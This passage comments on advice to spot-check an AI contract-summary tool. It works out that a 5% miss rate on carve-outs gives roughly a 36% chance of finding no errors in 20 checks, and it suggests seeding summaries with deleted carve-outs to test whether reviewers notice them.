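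That is sensible advice about the tool, provided the sample is large enough. If the tool misses a carve-out in 5% of contracts, a lawyer who checks 20 of them has about a 36% chance of finding no mistakes. The advice also depends on the lawyer noticing a missing carve-out when comparing the summary with the contract. A firm could test this by deleting a few carve-outs from the summaries before the lawyer checks them.
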